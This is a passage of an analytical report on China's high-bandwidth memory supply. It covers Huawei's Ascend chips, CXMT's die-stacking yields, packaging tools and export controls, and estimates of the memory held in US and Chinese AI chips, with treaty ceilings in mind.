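Reports of quantities need the same care. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 950 SuperPoDs, its name for large groups of chips wired to work as one machine. That figure probably covers every kind of Ascend SuperPoD, as 杨 and 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026) report, and the 950 systems have only begun large-scale commercial use. Huawei had already deployed more than 300 of an older type by September 2025. If all 1,000 were 950 systems with 1,024 chips each, the size Huawei exhibited in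 July, they would contain over a million 950s (derived), about as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

The commercial use of 950 SuperPoDs also does not prove that HiZQ 2.0 is shipping. Huawei designed its full-size 950 SuperPoD around the 950DT, but Xu said that the 950PR would also come in SuperPoD servers. The two chips share a compute die, so a system's computing speed does not distinguish them. Its memory total may not either, because it presumably includes ordinary memory elsewhere in the servers. The machine exhibited in July had 256 TB of shared memory, or about 250 GB per chip, which is more than either version carries (derived).

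### Why one compute die has two memories

Each version suits a different stage of answering a user: prefill, in which the chip reads the prompt, or decode, in which it writes the reply. Decode depends much more on memory bandwidth.

The Ascend 950's compute die can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Dividing that by memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must do per byte read to avoid sitting idle, which is roughly 625 in the 950PR and 250 in the 950DT (derived). An 8-bit weight takes up one byte and needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The 950PR therefore has to process about 310 tokens together to keep the die fully used, and the 950DT about 125 (derived).

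A prompt of several thousand tokens easily exceeds both numbers, so faster memory would speed up prefill very little. In decode, a single user provides only one token at a time, far below either number, so the 950DT's faster memory lets it generate text up to 2.5 times as fast.

According to Xu, the 950PR is for prefill and for shopping and social media recommendation systems, both of which do a lot of arithmetic on each byte. The 950DT is for decode and training, which need more bandwidth. Xu also said that prefill requires more and more computing because prompts are growing as people use more AI agents.

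Epoch AI also suggests that Huawei did not have enough HBM for all its chips and saved it for the work that needs it most. The timing supports this, since the 950PR entered mass production when CXMT was making very little HBM, and the 950DT was due as CXMT's output grew. But Huawei might have wanted a cheap prefill chip even with plenty of HBM. Nvidia buys more HBM than anyone else, yet it sells the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which uses ordinary graphics memory and matches the 950PR's bandwidth and its computing speed at 4-bit precision.

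### Whether the 950PR's memory is HBM at all

Huawei calls HiBL 1.0 a low-cost HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones and laptops.

One piece of evidence is a purported photograph of the chip. It shows two compute dies in the middle, what look like input and output dies beside them, and large modules above and below that seem to be memory. These modules are too far from the compute dies to be HBM, but the distance would suit LPDDR. If genuine, the photograph would be the best evidence, but Epoch AI does not vouch for it.

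The low bandwidth supports the same conclusion. The 950PR has as much memory as the older 910C but half the bandwidth. For each gigabyte of capacity, it moves 12.5 gigabytes a second, compared with 25 for the 910C's HBM2E and at least 33 for typical HBM3 (derived). That would be unusually slow for HBM introduced in 2026. But a manufacturer could deliberately make slow HBM to save money, so low bandwidth alone is not conclusive.

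Supply is the more persuasive argument that HiBL 1.0 is not true HBM. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 of these chips in 2026, and at the start of the year CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR but too little HBM for even a fraction of them. If HiBL 1.0 were true HBM, Huawei would need another source for 96 million GB of it (derived), about four times the domestic HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to receive in the whole year.

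Epoch AI also allows that CXMT may have designed a custom memory for Huawei that is neither standard LPDDR nor standard HBM. The companies would not need to follow an industry standard, since the memory would have only one supplier and one customer. Later in its analysis, Epoch AI drops the "likely" and calls the memory LPDDR, which is more than its evidence supports. A teardown of one 950PR would probably show which type of memory it uses.

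Until then, an estimate of Chinese HBM should leave the 950PR out and list its memory separately. Accepting Huawei's label would raise the estimate of Huawei's domestic HBM for 2026 from about 23 million GB to 119 million GB (derived). The treaty's definitions would need to specify whether a ceiling counts such memory.

### The conference paper due in February 2027

The International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), a leading conference on chip design, published a draft programme on November 23, 2026. According to IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026), it includes four papers from Huawei. In one of them, due in San Francisco on February 16, a team from Shenzhen will describe a custom HBM with five layers, 4,096 data lines and built-in memory controllers. Its makers bond whole wafers directly together, copper to copper, before cutting them into stacks.

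Bloomberg reported on November 26 that the paper's design has twice the data-pin density of the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, as relayed by TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). The paper's title gives only the number of data lines, which is twice the 2,048 in the HBM4 standard. It doesn't give the area they occupy, so the density could be more or less than double.

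The title also omits the speed of each line, which is needed to calculate the bandwidth. At the same conference, Samsung will present an HBM4E stack that runs at 17 gigabits a second per line, or about 4.35 TB/s across its 2,048 lines. Huawei's design would match that bandwidth at 8.5 gigabits a second per line, but at 2 gigabits it would reach only about 1 TB/s, less than today's HBM3E (derived). Using many slow lines would suit a company without access to the best manufacturing, but the programme does not show whether Huawei chose that approach.

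The capacity is also unknown. One of the five layers may hold the controllers instead of memory. If four or five layers hold DRAM at 2 to 3 GB per die, as in the CXMT estimates, a stack would hold 8 to 15 GB (derived), compared with 48 GB for Samsung's. Such a stack could be fast and still count little toward a cap measured in gigabytes.

Huawei almost certainly has working samples, because ISSCC accepted its paper. The conference requires measurements from real silicon and rejects papers based only on simulation, as 李 (2026) explained in a Chinese business newspaper article, *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*. But a team can measure a handful of good samples from a process in which nearly everything else fails, and a paper need not include the yield, the cost, the monthly output or the factory that made the wafers.

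The established makers' plans suggest that volume production is some way off. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) reports that SK Hynix expects to use this kind of bonding at scale only for HBM4E or the generation after it, and that adding layers makes yields harder to control. Huawei could reach volume production sooner with only five layers, but it would still need a DRAM supplier. CXMT is a candidate because it will present an ordinary memory chip that also uses copper-bonded wafers at the same conference. No published evidence connects the two projects.

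Huawei will present the paper in the same quarter in which it plans to launch the 960DT, but this timing does not show that the design is inside that chip. 王 found it unclear whether the design has any connection with the Ascend memories. Faisal (2026) reports in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* that Bloomberg also cautioned that it was unclear how far Huawei had put the design into practice. The report that the 960DT will rely on Korean memory makes a connection even less likely.

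### A checklist, applied to HiZQ 2.0

HiZQ 2.0 matters most for a count of Chinese HBM because it is the only memory that Huawei has named, scheduled for 2026 and given a speed that requires something like real HBM. Huawei lists the 950DT, which uses this memory, in 96 GB and 144 GB versions, both at 4 TB/s. Epoch AI assumes that the chips shipping in 2026 are the smaller version, with four stacks of 24 GB. If the larger version also has four stacks, each must hold 36 GB (derived). A stack of that size would normally need twelve dies instead of eight, which would make it harder for CXMT to produce. Multiplying the number of chips by the advertised 144 GB could therefore overstate the total memory by 50%.

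| Question | What would answer it | HiZQ 2.0 in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it really HBM? | A teardown, or the layout of the package | Probably, given its bandwidth of about 1 TB/s per stack (derived) |
| What did the company design? | A technical paper or data sheet | Huawei claims the design but has not said which parts are its own |
| Who makes the DRAM dies? | Markings on the dies, or supplier records | Unnamed; Epoch AI assumes CXMT and XMC, plus smuggled stacks |
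| Does it reach the advertised speed? | Tests by customers | Unconfirmed; four stacks at HBM3 speed would give about 3.2 TB/s, not 4 (derived) |
| How much memory does each shipped chip carry? | Product labels and invoices | 96 GB is a safer assumption than 144 GB |
| How many chips exist? | Shipment records or inspection | Unknown; Epoch AI's figure of about 320,000 for 2026 is a forecast |
| Does it add to known supply? | The name of a manufacturer not yet in the estimate | No evidence that it does, so add nothing to the totals for CXMT, XMC and smuggling |

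## Checking China's capacity to stack and package memory

Turning working DRAM dies into usable HBM requires thinning them, joining them in stacks of at least eight and mounting each stack beside a processor. The estimates of CXMT's output account for stacking with a single modelled figure, a back-end yield of 70%. If the actual yield is lower, or if China has too few packaging lines, CXMT could start every wafer in the forecasts and still deliver much less memory than estimated.

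At 30,000 HBM wafers a month, with 550 dies on each and 35% of them working, China's packaging lines would receive about 5.8 million good dies a month, enough to attempt 720,000 eight-die stacks (derived). At the 100,000 wafers a month forecast for 2028, with the same die count and yield, they would have to attempt 2.4 million stacks a month.

### From wafer to finished stack

Manufacturers make the vertical connections first, while the dies are still part of the wafer. An etching machine cuts holes into the silicon. Zakaria puts the holes at 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 deep. Other machines line them with an insulating film and fill them with copper. Applied Materials' *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* explains that crowded and sparse parts of the pattern distort the electric current during plating, so some holes get more metal than others.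 Uneven connections lower the yield of tall stacks. The problem is real, though Applied Materials has a reason to stress it because it sells a machine to address it.

The factory then glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds away the back until about 50 micrometres remain, roughly a fifteenth of the original thickness. This exposes the copper at the bottom of the holes. Silicon this thin bends and cracks easily, which causes many of the problems in later steps. Cutting machines separate the wafer into dies, and the maker sets aside those that failed their electrical tests, although any test done before thinning cannot detect damage the thinning caused.

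A bonding machine stacks the good dies on a base die, a filler closes the gaps between them, and the maker tests the whole stack. A packaging firm then sets the stacks and the processor's dies on an interposer. Failures at this last step are the most expensive because the parts have already passed their tests. One failed assembly of Huawei's 96 GB chip can waste four good stacks and two compute dies. A failed 288 GB chip would waste three times as much memory (derived).

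### Three ways to join the dies

Samsung and Micron use thermocompression bonding with a non-conductive film (TC-NCF). The film goes between the dies, and a machine presses and heats them one at a time. Pressing keeps thin dies flat, but it is slow.

SK Hynix has used mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF) since HBM2E. The company stacks all the dies, heats them together to form all the solder joints at once, and fills the gaps with a liquid epoxy compound. Zakaria credits this method with higher throughput and better heat removal. It is worse at controlling warped dies, so SK Hynix had to add a temporary bonding step. The method also depends on the epoxy compound, which SK Hynix developed over years with the Japanese company NAMICS and gets under an exclusive deal.

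Hybrid bonding joins copper pads directly to each other without solder, and also bonds the insulating surfaces around them. This lets the connections sit much closer together, but as 王 explains, it requires extremely flat surfaces, precise alignment and very few defects. Manufacturers can bond single dies or whole wafers this way.

It is unclear which method CXMT uses. In November 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* reported that the company would use MR-MUF for HBM3, and Zakaria relayed similar reports. Seven months later, Wang and colleagues still considered the question debatable.

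An analyst who knew which method CXMT uses would know which supplies to watch. With TC-NCF, the number of bonding machines matters most, because each die must be pressed separately. With MR-MUF, the epoxy could hold CXMT back even if it had enough machines. Some Chinese sources name a domestic company, Huahai Chengke, as CXMT's epoxy supplier. Zakaria could not confirm this, and expected the two companies to need years of joint work to reach a high yield. Hefei's state investors have taken control of Wenyi Technology, which makes chip-moulding equipment. That equipment would help with MR-MUF, but ordinary memory chips need moulding too, so the purchase is weak evidence that CXMT has chosen MR-MUF (inference).

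### What each added layer costs

If each added layer succeeds 97% of the time and one failure ruins the stack, 78% of eight-die stacks (0.97^8) and 69% of twelve-die stacks (0.97^12) would survive. The table shows the same calculation for other success rates.

| Success per layer | 8-die stacks that survive | 12-die stacks that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% |
| 95.6% | 70% | 59% |
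| 92% | 51% | 37% |

The third row matches the 70% back-end yield that Wang and colleagues model for CXMT's eight-die HBM3. If the success rate per layer stayed the same, switching to the taller twelve-die stacks that CXMT's customers want would cut output per wafer from about 404 GB to 338 GB (derived).

The real penalty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every layer as equally hard to add. Taller stacks need thinner dies, which warp more. Wang and colleagues report that even the leading makers are struggling with cracked dies and heat in twelve-die HBM4. Other failures can ruin a stack of any height, such as a bad moulding step under MR-MUF.

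These figures apply when the maker can choose which dies to stack. Wafer-to-wafer bonding doesn't allow this, because it joins whole wafers before they are cut, so bad dies end up in stacks with good ones. If 35% of dies work and failures are random, all eight dies in a column will work about once in 4,400 columns (derived). Eight wafers with 550 positions each would then yield, on average, about an eighth of one working stack. If the dies were instead cut and tested before stacking, the same eight wafers would supply enough working dies for about 190 stacks, before bonding losses.

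A much larger share of columns would work if the dies were better. At a die yield of 90%, 43% of eight-layer columns would work, and 59% of five-layer columns (derived). Wafer-to-wafer bonding therefore suits short stacks made from high-yield wafers. Huawei's design has only five layers, but at CXMT's modelled die yield of 35%, only about one column in 190 would work (derived). Spare memory cells can rescue some faulty dies, but the 35% presumably already includes those.

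YMTC's experience with flash memory, which Tom's Hardware considers highly relevant, may not carry over to tall stacks. YMTC bonds a wafer of memory cells to a wafer of control circuits. Bonding whole wafers leaves no way to exclude bad dies, which is a much smaller problem with two layers than with eight. To exclude bad dies and still bond without solder, a Chinese maker would need die-to-wafer hybrid bonding, which uses different machines.

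### Which tools China can buy

Epoch AI lists the tools for stacking chips by hybrid bonding and their main suppliers, and notes which tools export controls cover. Most of the early steps in hybrid bonding are the same for solder-based HBM.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Export-controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vertical holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools are, Tokyo Electron's are not |
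| Lining and filling the holes | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafer | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting it into dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | No |
| Bonding whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Hybrid-bonding single dies | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

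The list leaves out the thermocompression machines used in TC-NCF, but Zakaria found in late 2025 that no control restricted the sale of bonding equipment for HBM. As of 2026, Washington had not substantively updated its controls on chipmaking tools since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The November 2026 rule on remote access affects chip packagers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule's changes concern the advanced logic chips they export.

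China makes its own tools for the two steps subject to export controls. AMEC advertises an etcher that can cut holes 1 micrometre wide and several hundred micrometres deep, and Naura sells a competing machine. AMEC's advertised capability exceeds what HBM needs. Zakaria concluded that etching these holes would not hold CXMT back, but acknowledged that Chinese specifications may be exaggerated and the machines may be slower. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that Naura also offers machines for depositing the films inside the holes and for cleaning wafers before bonding.

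Naura unveiled a hybrid bonding machine in March 2026, and Maxwell has reportedly developed one. Hwatsing is the leading Chinese supplier of the polishing machines that make surfaces flat enough to bond. U-Precision also sells equipment for packaging HBM, though Tom's Hardware could not establish exactly what it offers. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware also found no indication of how ready the new Chinese tools were for mass production. It warned that a factory filled with untried domestic machines could improve its yield more slowly, especially without good inspection tools. For now, Chinese packaging firms can buy most of the foreign machines.

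### Why an unlisted tool may still need a licence

A "no" in the table means that the control list does not name that kind of tool, but a sale can still be restricted because of who the buyer is. The December 2024 rule restricts supplies to factories that make "advanced-node" chips, and it redefined that term for DRAM partly to capture HBM (Federal Register, 2024). One of the definition's two tests is a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre of footprint. A single 24-gigabit die of 100 to 120 square millimetres has a density of 0.20 to 0.24, but stacking a second die on top raises the density above the limit (derived). If the Bureau treats stacking as production, a separate packaging house could count as an advanced factory even when every die that enters it is below the density limit (inference). The other test, based on memory cell size, may cover some dies even before they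 are stacked.

Under the same rule, a building's physical connection to an advanced factory is a warning sign for exporters, because production may run across both. That could matter in Hefei, where Wang and colleagues place two packaging and test companies, Peyton and Xinfeng, "within a street or a wall" of CXMT's factory. An inspector would have to check whether either building is connected to CXMT's.

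Two other parts of the rule affect packaging indirectly. The rule controls design software for advanced packaging, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. It also restricts parts sold to Chinese companies that build chipmaking tools, and drops wording that had limited this restriction to wafer-stage equipment. Naura may therefore have more trouble building a bonder than CXMT has importing one (inference).

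The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would go much further. The March text covers all tools for etching and filling the vertical holes, whatever their performance, which would close the gap that leaves Tokyo Electron's etchers uncontrolled. It would also deny nearly all equipment and servicing to any plant that manufactures at Huawei's direction, and to the plants of companies with joint development agreements with Huawei. Its definition of equipment includes foreign machines that contain chips made with American technology. A packaging firm that worked for Huawei could therefore lose access to an Austrian bonder and to the engineers who repair it, even though the bill does not name bonders. Tom's Hardware reported that lawmakers had removed a blanket ban on one kind of etching tool in committee but had left the bill's core proposals intact.

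### The firms that do the work

Tongfu Microelectronics has the clearest link to CXMT. Wang and colleagues describe a close, long-standing working relationship and expect it to have improved CXMT's stacking. Wccftech's *Huawei To Establish HBM Production Lines By 2026* relayed a DigiTimes report that Tongfu and a larger rival, JCET, were also handling packaging for Huawei's HBM project with XMC.

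JCET showed a packaging design for HBM3E at the Semicon China trade fair in 2026. Its bandwidth is 960 GB/s per stack, about four-fifths of the usual speed for that generation (derived). According to Mujtaba, JCET cannot manufacture the design itself and would have to outsource the work, so the design should add nothing to an estimate of supply. Huatian, the third of China's big packaging firms, has similarly long experience with ordinary chips. SJ Semiconductor, which began as a joint venture between JCET and the chipmaker SMIC, specialises in the last step, joining processors and memory on an interposer.

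XMC is the firm with a usable capacity figure. It bought equipment to package about 3,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware, but in January it was still developing its process for the vertical connections and had no HBM dies of its own. If the 3,000 figure counts DRAM wafers going in, XMC could handle a tenth of CXMT's forecast for the end of 2026. If it counts finished eight-layer wafers, XMC could use 24,000 DRAM wafers a month (derived). Until someone inspects the line, it is safer to assume the lower capacity of 3,000 DRAM wafers a month.

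Estimates for the other firms should likewise count stacks or interposer assemblies per month. Their total packaging capacity would be misleading because nearly all of it serves ordinary chips. Xinfeng, for example, gets more than 99% of its revenue from CXMT, which earns almost nothing from HBM.

### Whether packaging is a strength or an obstacle

Epoch AI calls packaging a relative strength for China, while Wang and colleagues call die stacking the major obstacle to CXMT's HBM. The two claims are partly about different things, since Epoch AI is discussing Huawei's plan to stack processor dies at the end of the decade. Its evidence is that Chinese firms have packaged the world's chips for decades, that YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, and that China can buy the tools. None of this shows that CXMT can stack eight dies, each thinner than a human hair, without cracking one. JCET, Tongfu and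 Huatian have worked mostly on much simpler packages.

Wang and colleagues also qualify their judgement, calling the packaging challenge "relatively more manageable" because CXMT and its partners face fewer export controls. In their model, wafer processing ruins 65% of the dies, and stacking then ruins 30% of the stacks. Perfect stacking would raise output by 43%. Raising the share of working dies from 35% to 85%, the low end of what Wang and colleagues consider normal for a mature version of this process, would multiply output by about 2.4 (derived). CXMT may never reach 85%, because HBM dies are larger and harder to make than ordinary ones, but it still has much more to gain from improving wafer processing than stacking.

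Given the study's own numbers, "major obstacle" seems too strong for eight-die stacks, but it could easily be right for twelve-die stacks. If thinner dies reduced the success rate per layer from 95.6% to 92%, only 37% of twelve-die stacks would survive, and stacking would lose nearly as large a share as the wafer stage does.

Reuters reported a 20% to 30% yield for HBM3E in October, but that figure may cover either stage or both, so it does not settle the matter. It does suggest progress has been slow. Some experts had told Zakaria that CXMT's HBM3 yield would probably not pass 40% until the second half of 2026, partly because of the new bonding method. HBM3E is harder to make, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

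The 70% back-end yield remains a reasonable assumption for eight-die stacks, but the figure for twelve-die stacks should be lower. Packaging is not a fixed limit on Chinese supply, because China can buy most of the machines and practice should raise the yield.

### Signs that the bottleneck has moved

The most direct evidence of what limits production is where unfinished goods pile up. If an inspector found tested dies waiting in storage, stacking would have become the bottleneck. If finished stacks were piling up, the bottleneck would be the interposer step or the supply of processors. Idle bonding machines would mean that CXMT was still short of good dies.

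Outsiders can learn something about China's stacking capacity by taking apart chips on sale, especially the 144 GB version of Huawei's 950DT, which probably needs twelve-die stacks. If they found CXMT dies in many of these chips, bought from ordinary customers over several months, that would show CXMT had solved its hardest stacking problem, whereas a single chip would show only that one stack had worked.

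Some equipment makers publish sales figures, but these are hard to interpret. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of machines for hybrid-bonding single dies, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. Besi's orders for hybrid bonders more than doubled in early 2026, but that figure covers all countries. Epoch AI calls the signal noisy. It is especially noisy for HBM, because CXMT probably still joins its dies with solder and Chinese firms may want Besi's machines for stacking processors. EV Group, which matters more for bonding whole wafers, is private and publishes no accounts.

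Even small orders of bonding machines could matter. If a thermocompression machine placed one die every ten seconds and ran 80% of the time, it would place about 207,000 dies a month. At that rate, 28 machines could handle all the good dies from 30,000 wafers, and 93 could handle those from 100,000 (derived). The ten seconds is an assumption, and slower bonding would require proportionally more machines. At thirty seconds, CXMT's partners would still need fewer than 300 machines for the 2028 forecast. A buyer could import that many within a year or two without standing out in trade statistics, so a treaty would do better to require declarations of bonding machines by serial number and site than to rely on those statistics.

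## Counting the memory each side has

Analysts usually count AI hardware in chips or in computing speed, so anyone who needs a total in gigabytes has to multiply the number of chips of each model by the HBM each chip carries, then add up the results. But companies rarely publish sales by model, and the two governments could reasonably disagree about which chips belong to which country.

### Chips made in 2026

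Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The table shows Epoch's median estimate for each model and converts it to gigabytes of memory. The totals are calculated from these figures.

| Huawei chip | Number | Memory per chip | Total HBM | Origin of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 128 GB, probably not HBM | None | Probably CXMT |
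| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 128 GB | 55 million GB | Foreign stacks, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 96 GB | 23 million GB | CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 96 GB | 8 million GB | Smuggled |

Huawei's 2026 chips therefore contain about 86 million GB of HBM, of which little more than a quarter is Chinese-made. That share may be an overestimate, because CXMT has been so late in starting volume production.

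The Wall Street Journal also reported a total of 1.5 million chips, but that does little to confirm the HBM total, which depends on the mix of chip models. If Huawei made 100,000 more 950PRs and 100,000 fewer 910Cs, it would make the same number of chips with nearly 13 million GB less HBM (derived).

Epoch AI expects 5.9 million Nvidia chips in 2026, up from 4.5 million sold in 2025, and estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers. Multiplying 23 million GB by 73 gives about 1.7 billion GB (derived), or roughly 285 GB per chip. That is believable because Nvidia is mostly making the B300 and the newer Rubin this year, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists the B300 at 288 GB.

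The 73-fold gap can mislead because it compares all of Nvidia's memory with only the Chinese-made part of Huawei's. Counting all the HBM in Huawei's 2026 chips narrows the gap to about 20-fold, and adding the 950PR's memory narrows it to about ninefold (both derived). But a treaty that counted the 950PR's memory would also have to count Nvidia's chips with ordinary graphics memory. Nvidia leads by only about four to one in number of chips.

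None of these ratios compares countries, because Nvidia sells chips worldwide and Google, Amazon and AMD also need HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026, which would put world output at about 3.3 billion GB (derived).

Epoch AI forecasts that the gap between Nvidia's usable HBM and Huawei's domestic supply will narrow to 11-fold by 2028 as CXMT and XMC expand and improve their yields. Its smuggling scenario implies that Huawei's domestic supply would then be at least 267 million GB, while Nvidia's usable HBM would be about 2.9 billion GB (derived). Although the ratio would fall, the difference would grow from about 1.7 billion GB a year to 2.7 billion. A negotiator setting a ceiling in gigabytes should pay more attention to the difference, because the falling ratio could make the two sides' needs appear to be converging.

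### The installed fleet on the American side

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. "Hopper" covers both the H100, with 80 GB of memory, and the H200, with 141 GB, and Nvidia does not report them separately. Four million Hoppers could therefore hold from 320 to 564 million GB (derived). Epoch AI estimated the split from press reports on production and inventories, which suggest that Nvidia had shipped about 1.3 million H200s by the start of 2026.

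The number of Blackwells is less certain. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue and chip prices to estimate sales of about 2.5 million for the same period, instead of 3 million. The difference is about 100 million GB of memory (derived), nearly as much as in all of Huawei's chips from 2024 and 2025.

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon had 2 to 3 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, based largely on two huge data centres that it built for the AI company Anthropic. Google does not disclose how many of its own chips, called TPUs, it has bought, so the paper bases its Google estimate on the company's spending of about $19 to $20.5 billion over 2024 and 2025. How much memory that money bought depends on the model, since $1,000 buys about 6 GB with the small v5e and 16 GB with the v7 (derived).

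| Chips sold outside China by the end of 2025 | Number or value | HBM (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2.7 million | 0.22 billion GB |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.3 million | 0.18 billion GB |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 3.8 million | 0.91 billion GB |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2.5 million | 0.24 billion GB |
| Google TPUs, 2024 and 2025 | $19 to $20.5 billion | 0.12 to 0.32 billion GB |
| AMD Instinct, 2024 to September 2025 | About $9.6 billion | 0.13 billion GB |
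| Total | | About 1.9 billion GB |

The Blackwell row is Huang's 3 million plus a rough estimate of 800,000 for November and December, based on Nvidia's revenue. The table leaves out Nvidia's older A100s and Amazon's earlier chips, which would add somewhat to the total if still running.

Memory bandwidth can be used to check this total. According to Epoch AI, the AI chips shipped worldwide since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million TB/s. Each gigabyte of memory provides about 28 GB/s in a B300 and about 42 GB/s in an H100. Dividing the combined bandwidth by 35, the middle of that range, gives 2.0 billion GB of memory, and dividing by the two ends gives 1.7 and 2.5 billion (derived). Adding China's own chips and legal imports to the 1.9 billion GB in the table gives about 2.2 billion, which is within those limits. But both methods rely on the same sales estimates, so this checks only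 the conversion from chip sales to memory.

Some of this memory is outside the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The United States therefore has about 80% of the computing power outside China. If it has the same share of the memory, and if chips in the table with about 0.07 billion GB of memory were later smuggled into China, the United States had about 1.5 billion GB at the end of 2025 (derived).

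This shortcut works only if American data centres have roughly the same mix of chips as those in Europe or the Gulf. It would give far too low a figure for China. Ten per cent of the world's memory would be about 0.2 billion GB, but counting China's chips by model gives nearly twice as much, because they carry a lot of memory for their computing speed.

### The installed fleet on the Chinese side

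| Chips in China at the end of 2025 | Number | HBM (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 38 million GB |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 83 million GB |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 135,000 | 11 million GB |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.4 million | 135 million GB |
| Nvidia A100, A800 and H800, bought legally | Unknown | 15 to 48 million GB |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 23 to 226 million GB |
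| Total | | About 370 million GB; range 300 to 540 million |

H100-equivalents measure a chip's computing speed as a multiple of the H100's. The central total uses 30 million GB for the older Nvidia chips and 70 million GB for the smuggled ones.

The figure for the older chips is an indirect estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has officially sold China the equivalent of 400,000 H100s since 2022. H20s, each with about 15% of an H100's computing speed, account for about 210,000 of that total. If the remaining 190,000 came entirely from H800s, those chips would hold 15 million GB of memory. If it came entirely from A800s, which are slower but also have 80 GB each, China would have needed about three times as many chips, and they would hold 48 million GB (derived).

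Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power, measured by rated speed. However, Nvidia's H20s alone hold more memory than all the Huawei Ascends in the table. Nvidia cut the H20's computing speed to satisfy export rules but left it with 96 GB of memory, more than the standard H100 has. China's negotiators might therefore prefer a cap on computing speed, because these chips would use up very little of the allowance (inference).

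Alibaba's chips are missing from the table because Epoch AI's sales data do not cover them. Epoch AI thinks the designers it leaves out together probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. China's entire share is also about 10%, so even a small part of the missing chips could noticeably raise the Chinese figure. The true total is therefore probably somewhat above 370 million GB.

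The uncertainty about smuggled chips is much larger. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be roughly a third of China's computing power. Those chips would hold 53 million GB if they were all H100s and 93 million GB if all H200s (derived). Epoch AI says its estimate is somewhat higher than those of the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, although each median falls within the others' ranges. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips could hold more memory than all of China's domestic chips.

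### The stockpile of foreign stacks

Chinese companies also stockpiled loose HBM before the export control took effect. Epoch AI estimates the stockpile at about 13 million stacks of 16 GB each, or 208 million GB (derived). Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024. The stockpile is about nine times the amount of Chinese-made HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to receive in 2026.

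Most of the 208 million GB stockpile is already inside Huawei's chips, so adding it to the fleet would count the same memory twice. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stockpile, or 166 million GB, went to Huawei. Huawei then built about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which used up 122 million GB after allowing for a fifth of the memory lost in packaging. The remaining 45 million GB was enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Huawei also used smuggled HBM in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for 150,000 more. It would therefore have started 2026 with about 69 million GB of loose stacks (derived), which Epoch AI expects it to use up during the year.

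The leftover amount depends heavily on the starting figure. Elsewhere in the same analysis, Epoch AI describes the stockpile as "more than 10 million" stacks. If it had been exactly 10 million, with everything else unchanged, about 6 million GB would have been left instead of 45 million (derived). Huawei might then have run out early in 2026 and made far fewer than 430,000 910Cs. The 20% that went to other Chinese firms, about 42 million GB, is even harder to trace.

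Smuggled HBM is a smaller and less certain supply. Epoch AI's figures imply enough for about 19 million GB in finished chips in 2025 and 8 million in 2026 (derived), though it cautions that these are a scenario. It infers the volumes from suspicious revenue, assuming $15 per gigabyte. A Shenzhen broker this year quoted $4,000 per unit of HBM3E, which works out to $111 to $167 per gigabyte, depending on the size of the stack (derived). If the sellers earned close to that price, the same revenue would represent about a tenth as much memory. The 2026 figure therefore looks more likely to be too high than too low, unless this method misses large sales.

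### Licensed H20 and H200 sales

Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024. It sold another $4.6 billion worth in the spring of 2025, which works out to roughly 400,000 chips, before the US government stopped the sales in April.

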